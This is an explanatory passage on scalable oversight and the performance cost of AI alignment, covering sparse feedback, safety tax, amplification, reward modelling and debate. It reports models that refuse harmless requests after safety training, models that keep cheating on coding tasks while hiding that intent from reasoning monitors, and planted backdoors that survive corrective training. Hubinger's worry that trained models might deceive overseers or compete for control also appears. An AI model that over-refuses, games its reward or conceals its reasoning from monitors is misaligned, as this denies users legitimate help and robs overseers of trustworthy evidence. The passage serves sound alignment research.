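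| Judgements made in those trials | 99 | about 100 |

The last row hardly changes. Learning the difference to this precision takes about a hundred judgements at either rate, and the lower rate only spreads them over ten times as many trials. Sparse oversight is therefore cheap if training needs all those trials anyway. On a task that takes 100,000 trials to learn, a hundred judgements add 10% to the cost, but on one that takes 10,000 they double it. (Real training needs more judgements than this, because the difference varies from action to action and the agent has to learn what it depends on.)

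This fits Christiano's view that the amount of expensive feedback needed depends on how much complexity people's preferences add to that of the task itself. If the preferences stay about equally complex while the tasks get harder, the number of judgements needed stays fixed, but each one can still become more expensive.

A more accurate substitute for the overseer's score reduces the variance a lot, because the variance depends on the square of the difference between the two. Christiano suggests training a model $A'$ to predict the overseer's score $A$, giving its prediction as the reward on every trial, and adding a correction of $(A-A')/\varepsilon$ on the sampled trials. He would set $\varepsilon$, the fraction of trials sampled, at about the predictor's typical error. A predictor that is usually off by 0.01 would then need the overseer to judge 1% of trials, and the added variance would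 be only about 0.01.

If all this works, even a very slow alignment method can be useful. An aligned system a tenth as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could oversee the training of an efficient aligned one.

### Disasters that the sample misses

The calculation is much worse when $A$ and $R$ agree almost everywhere but differ enormously on a few actions. Suppose one step in a million is a disaster that the cheap reward scores as 1 and the overseer would score as −1,000. In ten million steps of training, the agent causes about ten disasters. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the overseer has about a 1% chance of judging any of them. So in about 99 of 100 training runs the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong, and in the other it usually gets a single correction of about minus one million. The estimate is still unbiased, but that doesn't help a developer who trains the system only once.

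Predicting the overseer's score doesn't solve this, because the predictor is trained on the same sample, which probably contains no disasters. Its measured error will look small for the same reason. Judging every step would catch all ten disasters, but oversight would then cost a hundred times as much as the steps.

Optimisation makes the problem worse by steering the agent towards actions that $R$ overrates. Christiano acknowledges that the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ comes from adversarial errors of this kind, not from the amount of information the agent needs. Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for a random sample to include one, but the search also takes resources.

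### Whether the agent must anticipate its overseer

Sceptics doubt that the trained agent runs without extra overhead. An agent that may face an elaborate evaluation has to choose actions that would pass it, so it must predict what the overseer would conclude after hours of argument among AI assistants. A rival whose overseer approves anything that isn't obviously dangerous can skip this work. The objection is strongest when an AI system proposes a change to its own design and a cautious overseer wants to know why the change is safe. Producing an explanation that the overseer can follow, and waiting for the verdict, might easily take more time and effort than inventing the change did.

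One answer is that the agent has to produce an explanation only if someone asks for one. If an explanation takes a hundred times as much work as the project, and the overseer demands one for one in 10,000 projects, chosen at random, explanations add 1% to the average work per project. On the other projects, the agent does what it expects to be best. Noticing a fatal flaw in the plan is part of planning well, so it isn't extra work.

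This answer works only if the best plans are also plans that the agent could justify when asked. If the overseer would reject the best accelerator because nobody could make a convincing case for it, the agent learns to propose a worse one. Sparse sampling can reduce the expense of judgements without making a good design easier to defend, so no choice of $\varepsilon$ reduces this performance tax.

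Christiano aimed for no overhead, but he suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or maybe even twice as much.

### What safety training has cost in performance

Early measurements suggested that alignment training reduces performance less in larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes one set of experiments in which training on human feedback lowered benchmark scores for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised them for models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

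The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long reasoning. Accuracy in the table is the average over three mathematics and science tests, and the last column shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful requests.

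| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, but with DirectRefusal it removed everything that reasoning training had added. Results for other models varied. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a science test by only one point but did little to improve its safety. A third model lost eight points and became slightly more harmful.

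Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Other researchers have since changed this crude recipe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including using safety examples distilled from an existing reasoning model and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves some of the alignment training earlier by adding synthetic data to the pretraining mix, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

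The boldest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. They train on safety and reasoning together. At each step the training algorithm computes one direction in which to adjust the parameters for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

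$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

To a first approximation, the safety adjustment then does not harm reasoning. But real training steps have a finite size, so they leave errors that can add up over many steps.

The measured changes in ability are small and include both gains and losses. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 671-billion-parameter model dropped from 86.6 to 85.3 on a knowledge test. Safety scores for the three smaller models rose a great deal.

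But the 7-billion-parameter model also refused harmless requests much more often. Its refusal rate on three sets of them rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even though Sun and colleagues had included harmless prompts in the training to prevent this. Without those prompts, the rate rose to 47.7%. Many of the test requests superficially resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The extra refusals still count as lost performance by Leike's definition, but Sun and colleagues leave them out of the tax, which they define as lost reasoning accuracy.

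*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together, and warns against assuming that some loss is unavoidable. The measured loss also depends on the baseline, and developers rarely release the unaligned version of a model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead compares released models with copies whose refusal mechanism has been disabled. This is a reasonable way to estimate the loss caused by refusals, but disabling them would not necessarily restore an ability that the model lost during safety training.

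### How the cost of correction changes with size

Most of these studies compare one model before and after training. Canale tries to measure growth directly. He writes the effort needed to bring risk $r$ down to a fixed target, in a model of size $N$, as

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}.$$

If the budget is proportional to $N$, the share needed to correct the risk falls as $N$ grows when $\alpha_r$ is below 1 and rises when $\alpha_r$ is above 1.

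Canale applied the same corrective training to Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until each met the target. For the backdoor, he used five sizes up to 14 billion. Processing one training example requires computation in proportion to the parameter count $N$, so if a correction needs the same number of examples at every size, the total computation has an exponent of 1 in $N$.

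| Risk | Exponent for computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers to questions | −0.05 | Share of the budget falls |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as a wish for power | 0.48 | Share of the budget falls |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | Too uncertain to classify |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known to the developer | 1.01 | Too uncertain to classify |
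| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | Backdoor survived at four of five sizes |

In a separate analysis of small text classifiers, the computing needed to make them resist one kind of attack grew as $N^{0.60}$.

The favourable exponents are averages over a wide range of model sizes, and much of the advantage comes from the smallest models. Among the largest models, the cost of both corrections may be growing about as fast as model size. The result for false answers also depends on the target, which large models start out closer to. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and became too uncertain to classify.

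A more basic limit is that the exponents cover only the computing spent on correction. For models of 3 billion parameters and more, evaluation took 45–71% of the processor time, and Canale did not count the work of discovering the failures. His test questions had two possible answers and an answer key, so the training signal took almost no effort to produce. If people can't judge the work, producing that signal will probably take most of the effort, which these exponents don't measure. The backdoor results show how much knowing what to correct can matter. When the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but without that knowledge 4,096 examples usually weren't enough.

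Canale also proves that if the costs of different corrections add up, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose one correction takes 1% of the budget and grows as $N^{0.5}$, while another takes 0.01% and grows as $N^{1.2}$. When the model is a thousand times larger, their combined share has fallen to about 0.07%. After another thousandfold increase, it has risen to 0.16%, and it keeps rising from there. Measurements on small models can therefore miss the risk that will matter most. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

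### The price of answers that others can check

Developers can also give up some performance to make oversight easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only for correct answers. It became good at the problems but began to solve each one in several different ways, and its working eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right, became slower and less accurate.

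They then trained for legibility with a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Each new round trains a new verifier on both kinds of solution. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the contractors found the helpful solutions easier to judge, although the training used no human ratings.

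By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

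Kim and Lee try to avoid it by splitting the job between two models. They train one, the solver, only to give correct answers. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. On their test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and their own version of the older method 22.3%.

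The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee note that their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which might explain part of its poor score. They also ran no tests with people, so the claim that the translations are easier for humans to follow rests on sample outputs. The tax has also partly changed form, because the system now writes two texts instead of one. This could nearly double the running cost if the texts are of similar length and the models of similar size.

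Whether this approach scales depends on the capability gap between the prover and the verifier. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, legibility training worked well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier stopped getting more robust. Poor tuning may explain some of these failures. If it doesn't, developers would have to enlarge the verifier along with the prover, and solutions the verifier can follow may eventually become too hard for people, whose abilities stay the same.

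Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers to train the verifier, and nobody has such problems for the accelerator. A translator that keeps the solver's answer may also support it with reasons the solver never used. This is harmless in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source, but it makes the translation poor evidence about what the solver was trying to do.

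### Written reasoning as a cheap source of evidence

A reasoning model's written reasoning might provide that evidence. Another model can read it for signs of cheating or deception, and monitorability is how well that reader can detect misbehaviour from the text. This kind of oversight costs little to run, because the system writes the text anyway and a weaker model may be able to read it. Nobody has to understand the model's parameters. The main drawback is that developers must give some things up to keep the reasoning informative.

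Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the problem in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote that it intended to. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training directly on the reasoning, even where that training would improve the model.

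Sun and colleagues' method trains on the model's reasoning, rewarding the model for assessing the safety of a request in that reasoning and for giving an answer that agrees with the assessment. On a benchmark that scores whether the reasoning handles risks properly, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25 to 78. The increase doesn't establish whether the model got better at recognising harm or only at writing reasoning that a grader would score highly.

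In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A developer can then pay for stronger monitors, accept a less capable model whose reasoning is easier to read, or rely less on the reasoning and more on other checks. It also has to measure monitorability again for each new model, because a monitor that worked on the last model can miss more on the next.

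## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

If a system improves and its overseer doesn't, the overseer will eventually miss something important. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid this by making copies of the system part of the overseer. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and developers train the next model to give the same answers as this team. The team improves as the model does, and its answers are then used to train a better model. The person only has to do small pieces of work that they understand.

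*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. It takes about ten years to see how a design works out, which is too slow for a training signal, and people's unaided judgements of the designs may be far from the best possible.

### From a hard question to a trained model

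Call the person $H$ and the current model $X$. One round goes like this:

1. $H$ reads "Which design is better?" and thinks of a smaller question that would help, such as "Which costs more in total?"
2. A copy of $X$ answers. $H$ then asks other copies which design is more useful to passengers and what could go wrong with each.
3. $H$ weighs the answers and gives a verdict. This takes value judgements, for example about how much risk to accept in return for a lower cost.
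4. The developer trains $X$ to predict the verdict from the question alone. This is the distillation step.

At the start, $X$ answers at random, so $H$ is effectively working alone. $H$ can still answer some easy questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ learns those answers too. If all goes well, $X$ ends up giving roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of $H$ would have given.

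The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the team's answers are still worth learning from. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives. They add that copies of $X$ shouldn't have these problems because each one has learned only to solve the problem it is given, which assumes that the training has worked.

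To save $H$'s time, the developer trains a second model, $H'$, to imitate how $H$ splits questions and combines answers. $H'$ then produces the training data for $X$, while $H$ keeps supplying new examples to train $H'$. Most of the value judgements that $X$ learns therefore come from $H'$ rather than directly from $H$.

### What distillation saves

Suppose $H$ splits the question into ten parts, and assistants split each part into ten again, for five levels of splitting in total. The bottom level then has $10^5$, or 100,000, questions, which is too many to answer for every training example.

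Distilling at each level avoids most of the work. Once $X$ can answer the questions at one level directly, a training example for the level above takes only about ten calls to $X$. If each level needs 10,000 examples (a made-up figure), training all five levels takes 500,000 calls. Without distillation, answering 10,000 top-level questions in full would take a billion calls for the bottom-level questions alone. After training, $X$ answers the transport question in a single call, so the scheme adds no computation when $X$ is used.

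Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. To find where an item is after 32 applications, the team asks where it is after 16, and then where 16 more would take it. Another problem was finding the shortest route through a network.

$X$ learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to $H$, depending on the problem. Producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$, but $X$ trained on each answer about ten times, so total computation only roughly doubled.

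If the factor of two held for larger systems, alignment would always take half of the training computation. That would fail Christiano's strict standard, though he thought society might be able to tolerate it. But the factor of two comes from a comparison with training on correct answers, which nobody has for the transport question. A rival would have to train on something easier to measure, such as passengers' reported satisfaction.

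In these experiments, a hand-written program played $H$ instead of a person, and it split the questions in ways already known to work. The results therefore support distillation but don't show that people can split real problems. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting.

### What distillation has to preserve

Someone who doubts the verdict of a full tree of questions can look up the estimate of construction costs it relied on, but a distilled model may never have made such an estimate. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to solve the problem in its own way, generally without following the steps $H$ used. They see this as an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately.

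It also removes the evidence that made the team's answer believable. For the saving to be safe, $X$ has to match the team on every kind of subquestion that later questions will depend on, including unusual ones. It must do so because its objective is to give the team's answer, not for some other reason that happens to produce the same answers in training. A model that copies the team except when a certain contractor is bidding would pass almost every comparison, and copies of it would then become $H$'s assistants in the next round.

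Hubinger examines a version of amplification with a safeguard against this. Whenever the developer updates the target that $X$ imitates, $H$ and copies of an earlier model inspect $X$ with transparency tools and look for inputs that make it misbehave. This overseer is always at least as strong as any target $X$ has learned to imitate. But $X$ can become stronger than its target if it finds a compressed way of doing what the target does, and Hubinger thinks the scheme needs this compression to be affordable. A model weaker than the overseer might also fool the tools.

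He suggests that it may be easier to check for a property that rules deception out. One candidate is myopia, meaning that the model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the team's answer, and not by the answer's consequences. Such a model has no reason to behave well now in order to get something later. Either check requires reading the model's internals, so if people can't read them unaided, the method can work only if the team can read them with its AI assistants.

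### Helping people to evaluate

In recursive reward modelling, the team scores work instead of producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, who wanted a method that was both scalable and economical, described it as a form of iterated amplification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

Suppose the city now wants an AI system to design the whole transport network. No official can evaluate the complete plan, so the developer first trains helpers for narrower jobs. One compares cost estimates with those of similar projects, and another summarises what the plan would do to each district. People can judge this work directly. Officials then use the helpers' reports to score complete plans. The developer trains a reward model to predict those scores and uses it to train the design system. Once trained, the design system can help people evaluate something harder, such as a plan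 for the whole region.

This depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues note that evaluation isn't easier for yes-or-no questions, and the same is true of "Which design is better?", since judging the bare answer "the second one" takes as much work as comparing the designs. They argue that asking for an explanation solves this, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

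They describe what the recursion adds with an analogy from logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a plan $x$ that passes the user's check $\varphi$, which corresponds to the statement $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ ("there is an $x$ such that..."). With one helper, the statement becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y),$$

which one can read as "there is a plan $x$ that survives every objection $y$". Each further level adds another quantifier. Leike and colleagues note that a finite number of alternating quantifiers is enough to express basically every formal statement mathematicians care about, and take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy takes for granted that the agents find the best plans and the best objections.

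The evaluation also has to be exhaustive. If no helper checks whether wheelchair users can reach the platforms, the designer can save money by leaving out the lifts. A model that imitates a team would only repeat the team's oversights, but reinforcement learning pushes a model to exploit whatever the scores leave out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what to check and another point out omissions.

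Hubinger sees advantages in recursive reward modelling over imitation. People only have to score results, not demonstrate how to do the work, and the designer can find ideas that no person would have had and strategies that take a long time to pay off. He is less sure that it is safe. Perfectly trained imitation would lead to a vast tree of people who ask one another for help, which Christiano calls HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). Developers can choose those people and tell them how to work. The corresponding tree for recursive reward modelling also contains optimised models, and Hubinger considers it a very open question whether the result would be aligned. If the models have goals for the final output, they might compete for control of the tree. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people would need transparency tools good enough to prevent deception in both the reward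 model and the agent.

One reply to Hubinger is that perfect training is a poor guide to real systems. Reaching HCH would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. The strictly optimal policy for almost any training objective is to tamper with the score, so developers can learn little from optimal policies about the systems they will train.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano doubted that the eventual solutions would divide neatly into outer and inner alignment. He finds it more useful to ask how much harm a single decision can do. If it can do very little, and the reward captures what people want well enough, developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes. This would work for an agent that adjusts bus timetables every week, but not for one that plans something the city will build only once.

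### Whether hard tasks split into judgeable parts

An experienced planner might see at once that a design will fail without being able to say which part of it is wrong. Hubinger worries that trees of people may be unable to reproduce such insights. If valuable tasks need them, amplification might still be safe, but it would lose to systems that don't have to work in steps. He adds that splitting tasks only has to work for the trained people who supply the data.

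Christiano and colleagues point out that subanswers only have to help a little, which is a partial reply. A final copy of $X$ can read all the subanswers and judge the design as a whole, and will then do better than a copy that never saw them. This shows that amplification can improve on $X$, but not that it can match the best unaligned rival.

The research non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. This is factored evaluation, a branch of what Ought calls factored cognition, which means splitting mental work into small pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged how well one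 step followed from its evidence. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 49 claims, 25 of them false, and collected 2,722 judgements.

| What the argument contained | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
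| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and the fullest version did better, but not by much. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. With the median judgement and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy for the same arguments fell to 55%. The data don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which sound like teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were older, but the evidence was scattered through the text and no short quotation could convey it. In most of the wrongly accepted arguments Ought examined, the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no support. Ought thought that larger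 trees with simpler steps would help, along with rebuttals in the experts' own words.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a much larger task. They trained versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, so they could help train a book summariser without reading the books. Without decomposition, each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much.

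For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best large model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Some of the failures came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. A flaw in a transport plan could be missed in the same way if every district report leaves out a small delay and the delays together make the timetable impossible.

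Current language models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this procedure to summarise one, but the people who check the summaries have the same limits as before.

### Whether errors grow or fade

Suppose that an answer at one level is right only if all ten answers below it are right, that each bottom answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that combining them adds no mistakes. With independent errors, the chance of a wrong answer after $d$ levels is

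$$1 - 0.999^{10^d},$$

which is about 1% after one level, 10% after two and 63% after three. By the fifth level a right answer is practically impossible.

Errors can also shrink if the team double-checks. Suppose three assistants answer each subquestion and $H$ takes the majority view. If their errors are independent, two or more of them are wrong about three times in a million, so the error at the next level falls from 0.1% to 0.003%. Under these assumptions, errors shrink from level to level if each assistant is wrong less than about 3% of the time, and grow otherwise. This takes 30 calls per example instead of ten. But the assistants are copies of one model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

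Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate. They thought that if developers could bound these errors, one could argue that the whole chain of agents is aligned, using reasoning similar to a proof by induction.

In the 2018 experiments, the model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than the model was on questions one level easier. These losses in accuracy were small enough that training still succeeded, but the experiments used well-defined problems with exact answers.

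Wu and colleagues had more trouble, because mistakes from every level accumulated in the final text and whole-book summaries were rated much lower than any single step. More training on the short passages generally improved the summaries one level up. But training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first section of a book, and their last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before, possibly because each model learns from summaries written by an earlier model and then has to work from its own. They never distilled the procedure into a model that goes straight from book to summary, so the experiment didn't test the step that makes amplification cheap.

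### Knowledge that a model cannot justify

A model trained on passenger records from thousands of cities may predict that people will abandon one of the designs within two years. If $H$ asks why, the best available explanation may be a pattern in the data that can't be turned into a step-by-step argument. $H$ then faces the same choice as the people evaluating the accelerator.

Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible information. It influences what a model does, but people can't reliably get it out by asking questions and checking the answers. For example, a model that predicts what someone will say next may contain detailed information about what that person is thinking. Developers can check the predictions against what the person says, but they can't check the model's description of the person's thoughts. If an aligned system can use only the information it can justify to its overseer,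 it is at a disadvantage to an unaligned system that can use all its information to pursue its own goals.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano divides writing good legislation into optimisation and prediction. Optimisation means finding a bill that scores well, and more computing makes an AI system better at it. Prediction means knowing which bills would do good, and he finds it unclear how a system could learn this from people and still exceed human ability. The case that frightens him most is an AI whose outputs are both especially valuable and especially likely to lead to disaster, each for reasons he can't follow. If he declined to use them, less cautious competitors would still use theirs.

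He calls the property that amplification would need "universality". Roughly, a team is universal with respect to a model if it knows everything the model knows, so that someone who understood both would never trust the model over the team. A universal team would solve the informed oversight problem.

Universality is more plausible if the model learned everything from the team. In the 2018 experiments, $X$ started with random answers and learned only from the team. A language model, however, has already learned a great deal from predicting text before it helps with any subquestion, and $H$'s questions may not elicit all of that knowledge. The requirements of low cost and opacity-tolerance conflict here, because pretraining makes the model competitive but also gives it knowledge that the team may never reach.

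### Critiques written by AI

A less laborious way to help an evaluator is to have a model point out specific flaws. An official who couldn't review the whole transport plan may be able to confirm that its budget leaves out a bridge. In 2022 William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's experiment, and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by language models helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Their measurements also suggested that even large models contained information about relevant problems that was missing from their critiques, a small-scale example of inaccessible information.

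If people can't judge the critique either, another model can criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) builds on the familiar idea that checking work is easier than doing it, and hypothesises that criticising a critique is also easier than writing one. In its experiments, people criticised one another's work, people evaluated chains of AI critiques, and AI systems evaluated AI output. The paper reports support for the hypothesis and says the pattern can continue for another level, to critiques of critiques of critiques.

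The transport budget shows why this could work. Suppose one critique is that the bridge is missing, and the reply is that it appears under road works on a certain page. The official then has to check only that page instead of the whole plan. Each exchange narrows the dispute, but the method covers only problems that somebody has raised. It also fails on obfuscated arguments, where everyone may know that there is an error but nobody can locate it.

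## Debate in theory: human effort, computing cost and hidden errors

A dispute like the one over the missing bridge can also be used to train the AI systems that conduct it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving two AI systems a question or a proposed action and letting them take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A developer can train both sides by having a model debate a copy of itself, so the critic is always as capable as the system it criticises.

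In a debate, the opponent saves the judge from checking everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the function to show that the value is right. The opponent objects that the trace misdescribes a library the function uses. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

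Irving and colleagues tried a very simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, which made the judge's job much easier than in an argument in words.

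### Why one line of argument can settle a question

The main theoretical result is that a judge can settle problems in NP by hearing from a single adviser, and every problem in PSPACE by hearing a debate with perfect play on both sides. NP and PSPACE are classes of problem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that one can check quickly, as the factors of a number prove that it isn't prime. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Quickly" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

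Suppose a board game lasts 40 turns and offers ten moves at each turn. A written proof that White can always win would have to answer all $10^{20}$ possible sequences of Black's 20 moves. But if two perfect players play a single game, a judge who knows only the rules can follow the 40 moves and see who won. If Black loses with the best possible play, Black would lose with any other play too. Similarly, a judge in a debate needs to consider only the opponent's best objection, because if that one fails, every other objection would also fail.

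The result assumes perfect play, but nobody knows how to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE in a feasible amount of time. It also assumes that the judge is right about the simple claim at the end.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is usually the scarcest resource, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript to reach the right verdict.

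Their bound comes from a procedure called cross-examination. Take a computation made of $s$ gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

1. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, ending with the answer.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts this or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, looks up its value and its two inputs, and checks that single step.

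If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong too, so an honest Bob always has something to point to. If every gate is right, he has nothing. It takes $\log_2 s$ bits to name a gate and three more to check it, so the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. That is about 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

The same procedure works on the judge's own reasoning. In the original form of debate, a judge may have to carry out a long calculation on everything the debaters said. Alice can write out that calculation, and Bob can point to an error in it. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This number can't be reduced much further, because a judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits when the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question. For a million-bit question, that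 is about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random reduces the number by at most a few.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows exactly. A person assessing an accelerator doesn't follow an exactly known procedure, and one bit in the theorem may correspond to a difficult judgement in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with debaters who have limited computing power, with opaque judges such as language models, and with questions about human values.

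The transcript can also be as long as the computation. A debate about a million gates may contain a million entries, even though the judge reads only 23 bits. For computations with few layers, a different procedure keeps the transcript short. The debaters start at the answer and work backwards, taking turns to point to the input that supports their side, until they reach a fact that the judge can look up. A million gates arranged as a balanced tree have about 20 layers, so this debate takes about 20 moves, but the honest debater has to know which input to point to at each move.

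### Errors that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power may not know which part of an argument to examine next, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with obfuscated arguments. Such arguments arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. She illustrated the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, tells both debaters that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. (Widely used encryption depends on this.)

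Alice argues that if the number had factors, one of them would be no larger than the number's square root. She divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can check by division. Bob wins only if he guessed right every time, a chance of about 1 in $10^{300}$.

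If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument, and Bob would again find nothing wrong. So the judge has no good way to rule when Bob finds no error. Ruling for Alice rewards false claims, while accepting Bob's word that there is an error somewhere rewards baseless objections. In this example Bob could avoid the problem by asking the judge to run the fast test, but there may be no such test for a long argument about an accelerator.

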